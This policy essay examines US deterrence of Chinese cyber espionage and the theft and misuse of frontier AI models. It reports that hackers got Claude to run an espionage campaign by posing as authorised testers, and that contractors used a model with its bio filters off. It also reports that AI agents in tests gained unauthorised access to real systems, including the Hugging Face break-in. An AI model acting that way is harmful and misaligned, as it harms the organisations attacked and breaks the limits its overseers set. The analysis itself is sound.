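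Ferren also thought that China could rebuild its hacking operations faster than American hackers could destroy them. If they shut down one contractor's servers, the work would move to another. He expected artificial intelligence to help defenders as well as attackers, and thought retaliation would tie up people that Cyber Command would need in a war with China. He believed cyber operations were most useful alongside conventional forces, and that the command had already given too little attention to working with them.

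The FBI's takedowns partly support him, since Volt Typhoon moved to another network, though the group may have lost months. But the number of hackers China has is mainly a problem for disruption. Punishment can work even if it leaves every hacker able to operate, as long as it hurts the leaders who give the orders.

Ferren doubted that this would work either, because China considers espionage essential to its security and technological independence. He noted that Washington had drawn red lines against commercial theft in 2015 and later against pre-positioning, and that China had crossed both. He thought that only consequences outside cyberspace could change Chinese behaviour, and that American leaders had shown little willingness to impose them.

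This is his strongest point, but it goes too far if it means that no Chinese operation can be deterred. A threat against all spying has to outweigh the value of all spying, but a threat limited to one kind of target has to outweigh only the difference between that target and the next best. With invented numbers again, suppose wiretap systems are worth 100 to the MSS, its next choice is worth 70, and it has an 80 per cent chance of success against either. Switching targets would lower its expected gain from 80 to 56, so the threat would have to outweigh only 24. A narrow threat might therefore protect the wiretap systems, but it would also push the hackers towards other targets.

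### The risk of escalation

Healey and Singh write in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (2025) that whether cyber capabilities escalate conflict is one of the most debated questions in the field. The danger of escalation is greatest when one side mistakes the other's purpose. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how this could happen in a crisis between the United States and China. Before an attack, hackers must enter and study the target's network, which looks much like spying. A government that discovers them may assume they are preparing an attack and use force. The article acknowledges that other researchers have found little evidence of such effects so far.

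If the United States broke into Chinese phone networks, as Senator Mark Warner has proposed, Chinese commanders could mistake the intrusion for the first stage of a war over Taiwan. The United States has the same trouble telling apart the purposes of Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon.

Timing probably matters more than the kind of operation. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that in calm periods, hacking can release pressure that might otherwise lead to something worse. In an acute crisis, however, each side may be tempted to use its cyber weapons early because it thinks they will work best in a surprise attack. A reprisal for Salt Typhoon in 2025 would therefore have been less dangerous than the same operation during a blockade of Taiwan.

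In the best-known American example, Cyber Command reportedly disrupted a Russian internet propaganda group around the 2018 congressional elections. An essay on Lawfare, a national security law site, concluded that the operation appeared to have reduced the risk to the elections with "no apparent blowback". It quoted Healey, who had written that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you". But a short disruption was useful because the Russians' work was tied to an election date, and a spying campaign that has already lasted for years has no such date.

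### The dispute over persistent engagement

Persistent engagement is supposed to work without the threats that these objections undermine. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who developed the theory behind it, argue that rival states' hackers are in constant contact, so a government that waits for an intrusion and then punishes it will always be late. In their National Interest article *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, they wrote that security depends on "seizing and sustaining the initiative". Under the theory, a state succeeds if it limits its opponent's gains or makes gains itself.

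They also expect this contest to become more stable. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) addressed the widespread fear that a more active posture would lead to escalation. Their idea of "agreed competition" is that rivals learn from repeated clashes what each will tolerate, without a formal agreement. In *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'* (2019), they argued that the United States could help shape those limits.

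Healey and Snyder disputed the prediction of stability in September 2026. They accepted that disrupting hackers might be sensible, but argued that a stable system needs something that pushes it back towards balance. An arms race, for example, can balance when a dollar spent on defence more than cancels a dollar spent on attack. They saw nothing comparable in cyberspace.

They also thought the rivals' goals were incompatible. In their view, Xi believes he needs to steal technology and be able to threaten American infrastructure, while Vladimir Putin feels safer if he can destabilise the West. Neither goal leaves much room for an unspoken agreement with Washington. If each side seeks dominance rather than just a share of the benefits, it will take larger risks before it accepts a limit. Healey and Snyder found more talk of dominance in Washington now than among earlier military leaders.

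Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying an opponent's last move, bears directly on retaliation. It won Robert Axelrod's experiments of around 1980, in which computer programs played a repeated game. Each player did best by cheating while the other cooperated, but both did better by cooperating than by cheating each other. The strategy works if both players agree on what counts as cheating.

Healey and Snyder imagine Cyber Command disrupting the network of China's intelligence headquarters after an especially serious intrusion, while accepting ordinary spying as normal. But American prosecutors might still indict Chinese hackers for ordinary spying, and American intelligence agencies would continue their own. Chinese officials could see the disruption, the indictments and the spying as one American campaign, and might even include an embarrassing American newspaper story about their leaders.

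After eight years of persistent engagement, the two scholars saw no obvious reduction in hostile hacking. They complained that Cyber Command's leaders told Congress about dozens of activities but no victories. Healey had asked in 2018 how long the approach would need to work and how anyone would know if it was failing. Without answers, the approach's supporters can always respond to bad results by asking for more of the same.

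The theorists Harknett, Fischerkeller and Goldman responded on 26 October in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (Harknett 2026). They welcomed criticism as a way to make the theory more precise. They also thought closer engagement with the theory could improve practice, because several countries' strategies now draw on it and civilian agencies have begun to act on it, citing the FBI's new cyber strategy.

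Healey and Snyder's test is hard to apply because the number of attacks could have risen without persistent engagement too, perhaps by more. By its theorists' own standard, persistent engagement succeeded if China gained less than it otherwise would have, and almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell whether that happened. But Healey is right that a policy needs some result that would count as failure, and choosing that result in advance is more important when success is hard to measure.

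Neither side of the dispute gives much support to a single reprisal for Salt Typhoon. Healey and Snyder doubt that retaliation leads to restraint. Harknett and his colleagues want the United States to keep the initiative, which it gives up if it waits for an intrusion and then punishes it.

### Doing nothing and the precedent of 2015

Doing nothing also has drawbacks, as Alexei Bulazel argued from inside the White House. Simmons thinks Chinese hackers have benefited from years of inconsistent American responses. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, also believe the United States is falling behind and want it to rethink what counts as a proportionate response.

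The argument that retaliation would deter Chinese espionage is reasonable, but the record does not prove it. In 2015, the United States discovered that China had stolen the records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, and it did not openly retaliate. Bigger campaigns followed, but hacking also increased after the United States adopted the more active policy of persistent engagement in 2018. China's intelligence needs may have mattered more than either policy.

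The September 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi is the best evidence that pressure can work. The United States had been pressing China over commercial cyber theft since at least 2013. In the weeks before Xi's visit, the discovery of the personnel breach led to calls to cancel the summit or reduce it to a working meeting, and the White House leaked that it was considering penalties, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*. Xi then promised not to support commercial cyber theft.

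Chinese hacking of American companies fell. Healey and Snyder credit sustained political pressure with one of the steepest drops on record, citing the American officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin and the security company FireEye. Simmons says the agreement had no real effect and notes that the lull coincided with a reorganisation of the Chinese military. The People's Liberation Army was moving the department responsible for much of its hacking into a new Strategic Support Force. That move may have temporarily reduced hacking regardless of the Chinese president's promise.

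FireEye's data fit both explanations. The company dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the promise cannot have caused all of it. But the decline also began before the new force existed, and shortly after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial theft. Most likely, exposure and the threat of sanctions contributed to the decline, and Xi's military reforms deepened it.

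The lull was over by 2017, when hackers took data on about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting company. Simmons treats that breach as a sign that the agreement had failed, but it is imperfect evidence because the hackers took mainly personal data, and the agreement covered trade secrets and other confidential business information. The MSS may also have taken over work that the military had given up.

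Even on the most favourable reading, the 2015 agreement is a poor model for deterring an operation like Salt Typhoon. The US threatened an economic penalty and made a demand narrow enough for Xi to accept without giving up political espionage. The agreement did not cover the theft of the personnel records, which resembles the telecom spying much more than commercial theft does.

### Britain's open threat

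Britain has recently tried speaking more openly about its offensive cyber operations. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, head of its Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, gave an interview to Sky News, days after King Charles opened a new headquarters for the National Cyber Force. The force, founded in 2020, combines military staff with officers from the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI6. Anews, a Turkish outlet, reported that Magowan had for the first time confirmed offensive operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

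The quotations in Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* are a little less definite. Asked whether the force was conducting offensive operations, Magowan replied "Absolutely" and added that Britain had been clear about it. He then named the four countries as threats and said there would be "a cost to them" for their own operations, but he did not describe any operation against China.

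A public threat could raise Beijing's estimate of *q*. But Chinese officials still do not know which actions would bring a British response or how much it would hurt. If their computers fail, they may not know that Britain was responsible. The force said in 2023 that it sometimes prefers adversaries not to realise that a cyber operation caused their problems, which can help disrupt them but makes punishment harder to recognise.

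Healey told Newsweek that attempts to intimidate these countries had long ago proved ineffective. The sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and Edward Snowden's leaks left little doubt about American abilities, yet attacks did not decline. He believed that rivals hurried to catch up instead. He suspected that governments now talk about cyber operations because such operations have become a normal part of military work and publicity helps commands get bigger budgets.

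His examples show that a reputation for skill is not enough to deter China. They are weaker evidence about whether a specific threat would work, because neither the sabotage nor the leaks told China what to stop doing. Magowan's interview did not either, and it is too recent to have had a visible effect on Chinese hacking.

### A law that binds the president

Simmons proposed a law that would address this lack of clarity by requiring a proportionate offensive response once an attack crossed a set threshold. He drew on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how negotiators and nuclear powers can gain by limiting their own choices.

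Simmons's proposed law would set thresholds for operations that disrupt critical infrastructure or compromise sensitive national security data. The theft of the wiretap lists would very likely meet the second. The president could presumably still choose the target and timing, but he could not decline to respond in order to protect a trade agreement. Sanctions alone would probably not satisfy the law unless Congress wrote it more broadly than Simmons proposes.

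Officials would have to decide what a proportionate response to espionage is. CSIS's *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity* describes exercises in which participants wanted to respond proportionately "as soon as we figure out what a proportional response is". One option is to copy a similar amount of Chinese data, but the NSA may already be doing that. If the United States damaged Chinese networks instead, it would be treating spying as worse than it says its own spying is.

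No law can make a president respond to spying that nobody has discovered. In the worked example, the expected gain from the operation was 80. If the United States discovers only half of such operations, even an automatic reprisal has a *q* of 0.5, and it must do more than 160 in harm to deter. That is more than the intelligence is worth to China, so a response limited to the value of what China took would be too weak. This problem is serious because Salt Typhoon went undetected for years.

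A president could also avoid a legal duty to retaliate by declining to say who was responsible. Attribution depends on secret intelligence, and courts would be reluctant to overrule the president's judgment. China could pass a similar law, and would then have to retaliate whenever it caught the NSA spying on it.

Simmons's law could not properly apply to Salt Typhoon itself. He writes that applying a new threat to an operation already under way would be arbitrary, since the hackers had no warning when they began. The law would instead be a warning about the next campaign. It could have some value as a statement of what the United States will not tolerate, even if the duty to respond proved hard to enforce.

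### The recommendations in *The Cyber Gap*

In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published *The Cyber Gap*, a report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi that combines offence, economic pressure and defence. The report deals mainly with Chinese access to American infrastructure, but it also covers espionage. It concludes that American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour, and that offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity.

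They nevertheless want the government to prioritise offensive operations against Chinese campaigns and the infrastructure that supports them. This is a noticeable change of emphasis for Ferren, who argued in January that offence could not substantially reduce Chinese hacking. The two positions are compatible if the operations are meant to slow the hackers while other measures take effect. The report also calls for more court-authorised takedowns and for credible plans to use sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies.

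Most of the other recommendations concern defence. Ferren and colleagues want Washington to require large technology companies to share information about Chinese hacking and to place sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure. A national system would pass on warnings in real time. These measures would also help deterrence, because the government can punish only the intrusions it discovers.

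They would make networks harder to enter by holding technology companies liable for selling insecure products and setting mandatory security standards for critical industries, with penalties for violations. They also recommend using artificial intelligence to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. They consider this urgent because they think the United States leads China in AI by only months, and because the same tools help attackers. They also want to rebuild the federal agencies that would carry out these measures.

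The paper expects China to keep getting in even if the government adopts every recommendation. The recommendations aim to make intrusions harder and stop one breach from spreading to thousands of other victims. This is more realistic than expecting a reprisal to end the spying, and many of the measures would also help against criminals and other governments.

The plan is politically difficult. New export controls could endanger the trade truce, and the FCC has already repealed its security ruling for carriers. Offensive operations and takedowns fit the administration's existing policy better, so it could adopt them and leave out the defensive measures that the report treats as equally necessary.

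## Attacks on AI companies so far and the US response to them

As of 5 December 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading AI model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, have suffered smaller losses. The US response to those losses is the best available evidence of how Washington treats an attack on an AI company.

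The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a lab might not notice the theft, and Salt Typhoon spent years inside American carriers before anyone noticed. A lab that discovered a theft might also keep it secret.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had infiltrated both companies. He has seen how the labs vet their staff and thinks they do it far too loosely. But NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no evidence from him of an actual spy.

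In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. No state is known to have been involved. Because many outsiders already had the weights, the leak is little evidence of how well a lab protects a model it doesn't share.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

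Executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not inform the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

A company on its own is poorly placed to rule out that a foreign intelligence service was behind a breach. OpenAI may have been right to do so, but it gave law enforcement no chance to check. The government may have learned of the breach from the press, more than a year after it happened, and is not known to have done anything about it.

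After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries. OpenAI later dismissed him. It said his warning was not the reason and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer plans

The government responded much more forcefully to the theft by Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

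These secrets concern the infrastructure for training and running models. A competitor who had them would still need to get the chips and train a model, but a thief who had a model's weights could skip the training.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google ID card to make it look as though he was in the office. Ding's indictment says Google learned on 29 December 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The FBI searched his home eight days later, and a grand jury indicted him in March 2024.

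On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Of the two crimes, only economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

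The judge saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after he finished uploading the files, so the application is poor evidence of his intent when he took them. The Justice Department has appealed.

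Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that it was $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

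On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up investor) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It could do so despite the espionage acquittal because the 2023 law it used does not require proof that a government was involved. The department had first used the law that February, against two companies and a Russian who brokered stolen secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

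MiraclePlus is a more prominent target than Zhisuan. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, founded it to succeed the Chinese programme of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up investor. The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

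ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". The ministry said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

### Hackers who used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its AI model, Claude, to run an espionage campaign. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it catches abusing AI, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026).

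The hackers used Claude to attack other organisations and took nothing from Anthropic itself. They got the model to help by telling it that they worked for a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion work, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

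Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts, warned the targets and worked with the authorities. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify that December. No US sanctions or indictments over the campaign have become public.

The attribution rests mainly on Anthropic's word. Outside researchers complained that its report contained none of the technical details, such as internet addresses, that they could have used to check its claims. Anthropic can see what its customers ask Claude to do, which is good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of who employs them.

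Closing the accounts ended this group's known access, but such abuse continued. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes further cyber operations that the company had disrupted over the previous six months, some by suspected state-sponsored groups. Anthropic can stop such users because Claude runs on computers it controls, but it could not stop anyone running a stolen copy.

### The dispute over distillation

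Chinese companies can also copy some of a model's ability without entering the lab's network. They can do this through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with the model, and attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had used services that resell access.

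These figures measure how much the companies asked, but how much they gained is much harder to establish. The answers show how a model responds and sometimes how it reasons, but not its weights, so a company copying the model still has to build a capable one of its own. Distillation is also harder to condemn as theft than a break-in. The company receives answers that the lab's system is designed to give, often for payment, and mainly does wrong by breaking the terms of service and lying about who it is. But the accounts were fraudulent, and millions of answers can save a competitor a lot of expensive research.

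In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American AI companies and to explore ways of holding the foreign actors accountable. Reuters reported that the State Department had told diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning about six China-based AI companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the companies had targeted Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) covered the warning on 9 September, about two weeks before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington. The trade truce evidently did not stop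 the agencies from publicly accusing Chinese companies, but the warning imposed no penalty on the companies.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. The threat gives Washington more to lose if it goes beyond warnings. Martindale adds that labs may be able to block direct distillation campaigns fairly easily, but a Chinese company can instead buy records of other people's conversations with a model, in which case the lab sees only ordinary customers.

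Until August, the argument about distillation was mainly about commercial advantage. That month, SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covered a claim that distilled American models were powering Chinese military applications. Washington distinguishes between stealing for companies and spying for national security, and if the claim is right, distillation serves both purposes.

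### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, a powerful model it offered only to selected organisations. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key for work nobody had assigned them.

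The contractors had access for several weeks, and could use Mythos Preview for about two of them. During that time the model ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no model weights or customer data.

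No public account links the contractors to a foreign government, and no US action against them is publicly known. The case matters because people with legitimate jobs at a supplier got past the restrictions on one of Anthropic's most sensitive models, and the company learned of it from someone else. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit people like them.

### A warning about quick attribution

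Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably done it during a test. Until then, a Chinese intelligence service would have been an obvious suspect. OpenAI published its findings in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

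There were other such cases that summer. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in a test environment connected them to the internet.

If the United States had blamed China for the Hugging Face break-in and retaliated within the first few days, it would have punished a country that had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI had the records to trace the attack and chose to report what it found. Investigators cannot count on such help when the intruder is a foreign intelligence service, so they will usually need longer to identify it.

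### How hard weights are to protect

A lab cannot keep its model's weights completely isolated, because it has to load them onto many chips to serve customers. Its engineers also need access to improve the model and repair the systems that run it. A thief needs only one complete copy, so each extra copy or authorised person creates another opportunity for theft.

The size of a model's weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to send the file out. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was using limits of this type. They are less effective against someone who can carry the weights out on a storage device or change the limit.

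RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the usual scale for judging a lab's defences. It identifies 38 ways of attacking a lab, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees, and sets five security levels, each defined by how strong an attacker the lab can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
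| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for deterring China, because level 3 is meant to stop criminals and level 4 is meant to stop states. Even level 4 might be too low for model weights that Beijing regarded as a top priority. RAND thought that no lab could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would need help from the government's security agencies.

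On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, made the finding sound worse by writing that both were below a "required" level 3. RAND's levels are recommendations, and no US law requires a lab to meet one.

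Neither company disputes the rating in the replies relayed by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. The rating is consistent with what Anthropic said in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security but did not claim that this would stop a state determined to target the company.

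Anonymous sources and general assurances are a poor basis for judging something this important. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has supported giving independent evaluators access to the labs' internal systems to assess their models and safeguards. If the evaluators could also examine how the labs store their model weights, the public would no longer have to depend on leaks.

Stricter access controls slow researchers down, and a lab that adopts them when its competitors don't may fall behind. The carriers had a similar reason to put off patching their routers, since they had to pay for the work but much of the harm from not doing it fell on other people.

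The labs also hold secrets that take up much less data than a model. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. A description of such a discovery might fill a few pages, so limiting outgoing traffic would do almost nothing to stop it from leaking.

### Who acted, with which instruments and how fast

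The companies usually acted first, because they controlled the accounts and the systems. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access in 90 minutes and closed the GTG-1002 accounts within days. The government's options then depended on whether a company told it what had happened. Google's evidence led to an FBI search within eight days. OpenAI told the government nothing in 2023, so the FBI had nothing to investigate.

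Prosecutors indicted Ding about two months after the search. They moved quickly because he lived in California and had used his employer's network. The State Department imposed sanctions about 31 months after the indictment, whereas the Treasury imposed its Salt Typhoon sanctions 143 days after the first press report on the group. The Ding sanctions came seven weeks after his sentencing, so the department may have been waiting for the trial to end, but it has not said so.

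The White House accused companies of distillation two months after Anthropic did, and the security agencies published their warning more than four months after that. The government had no suspect within reach and no obvious law to apply, and the companies it accused matter far more to Beijing than Zhisuan does.

The US did not respond more severely to cases with stronger links to the Chinese state. A judge found no adequate proof that Ding had meant to help Beijing, but he went to prison and five Chinese entities came under sanctions. Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to the Chinese state more confidently than any other case, yet the US announced no penalty for it. This difference matches the American distinction between commercial theft and espionage, but it also reflects how much easier it is for the US to arrest a suspect in California than a hacker in China.

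None of these cases led to a publicly known offensive operation against China, and officials are not known to have threatened one.

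## Would the theft of a frontier model change the response?

In the known attacks, AI companies lost documents, trade secrets and some control over who used their models. A theft of weights would be a much bigger loss, because the thief would have a working copy of the product. Washington would probably respond more angrily than it did to Salt Typhoon, and somewhat more harshly. But it would face most of the same obstacles, and China might already have gained much of the benefit by the time it acted.

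### How the theft would differ from the telecom spying

Analysts have to read stolen call records and wiretap lists, which lose value as people change phones and spies change their habits. A stolen model, by contrast, can do work for whoever runs it, such as writing software or searching for flaws in other people's code. Training the most powerful models costs billions of dollars, according to ProtoThema. A thief could run a stolen one without the developer's safeguards.

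The United States could not reverse the theft of a wiretap list or a frontier model, because the thief can make more copies. But a wiretap list is useful as soon as somebody reads it, while a frontier model needs many advanced chips to run at scale. Washington would therefore keep some influence over how much China could do with a stolen model. The model would also go out of date as labs released better ones.

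The telecom data was valuable to spies but had little obvious commercial use, whereas a frontier model's weights would be valuable to companies too. A Chinese company could sell the model's services without having paid to train it, though it would have to hide where the model came from. Officials in Washington also worry that the strongest models could solve the mathematical problems behind some existing encryption. ProtoThema reports a concern that foreign intelligence services are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A stolen model might help them read messages they had copied from a phone company years earlier.

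The Salt Typhoon hackers breached carriers that most Americans depend on, and their phone targets included a presidential candidate. The immediate victims of a theft of model weights would be one company and its investors. The response might depend partly on which company it was. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, and an administration in a dispute with a lab might prefer to blame the lab's security.

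The lab would also be the first to decide whether to tell anyone else, though existing rules would partly limit its choice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a European Union code of practice under which they should report stolen weights to EU regulators within five days. California's law on frontier models requires a report to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury.

Attribution would probably be harder than in the telecom case. Investigators there could compare intrusions at many companies over several years, whereas a lab might have only one theft to study. The suspects would include Russia, criminals, employees and, since the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents. Better evidence might appear later if a Chinese company released a model that behaved much like the stolen one, but distillation can also make one model resemble another.

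The US distinguishes between national security espionage and commercial theft, but stealing a frontier model could be both, because the MSS might take it for its own hackers to use and later give it to a Chinese lab. Officials in Washington would not know the purpose at first, so they would have some choice about how to classify the theft. Classifying it as commercial would make it easier to impose a penalty, because the State Department could use the same law as in the Linwei Ding case.

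Trump's argument that both countries hack each other would be weaker for model theft. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a non-profit that works on AI risk. The United States therefore has little reason to steal them. It would give up much less by accepting a rule against stealing weights than by accepting one against breaking into phone networks.

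### One theft from detection to day 150

The FBI began investigating the telecom intrusions around June 2024, so counting from then gives a rough idea of how fast the government responds once it knows about a breach.

| Event in the telecom case | Date | Days since the FBI began investigating |
|---|---|---|
| First press report | 27 August 2024 | About 85 |
| FBI and CISA confirm the investigation | 25 October 2024 | About 145 |
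| Agencies publish guidance for carriers | Early December 2024 | About 185 |
| Treasury sanctions one contractor | 17 January 2025 | About 230 |

Suppose security staff at an American lab discover that several terabytes of files, a complete copy of its best model, have left its servers. The MSS is responsible, but nobody in the United States knows that yet.

When the lab discovers the theft, it must decide whether to call the FBI. OpenAI did not call after a much smaller breach in 2023, but it would have a stronger reason to report a stolen model, because the files might still be on a rented server in a country whose police would seize it. That chance could disappear within hours, and it would already be gone if the lab took as long to notice the theft as the carriers took to notice Salt Typhoon.

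By about day 10 the White House would have to decide who would lead the response and whom to warn. The response to the telecom intrusions is fairly encouraging here, because agencies formed a coordination group that met daily, and their guide to hunting for the hackers helped uncover a ninth victim. Other labs would need similar help in case the thieves had entered their networks too, but CISA now has far fewer people to provide it.

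By day 60 the intelligence agencies might be fairly confident that China was responsible, although this could take much longer. The president could then confront Beijing in private and ask it not to publish the model or pass it to anyone else. Beijing might comply while denying the theft, because it also has reasons to keep a powerful model away from criminals. If American officials repeated their 2024 approach, they would make a general complaint and China would reject the evidence.

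If events followed the telecom timetable, a newspaper would break the story around day 85. Senators would demand retaliation, and the White House would have to decide whether to confirm the theft. The FBI and CISA took almost two months after the first telecom story to confirm their investigation. At that pace, the government would confirm the theft at about day 145 and would not have punished anyone by day 150.

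The government could well move faster than this. The FBI searched Linwei Ding's home eight days after Google learned what he had been doing, and a lab whose best model was stolen would give investigators more help than carriers that had not noticed the intruders. A public accusation might therefore come by day 100. The president would then have to choose a penalty, which diplomacy could still delay. Trump and Xi have never gone five months without meeting since May 2026, so a summit would probably fall within the 150 days. Trump was asked before the November summit about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, and he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

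### How quickly the stolen lead would shrink

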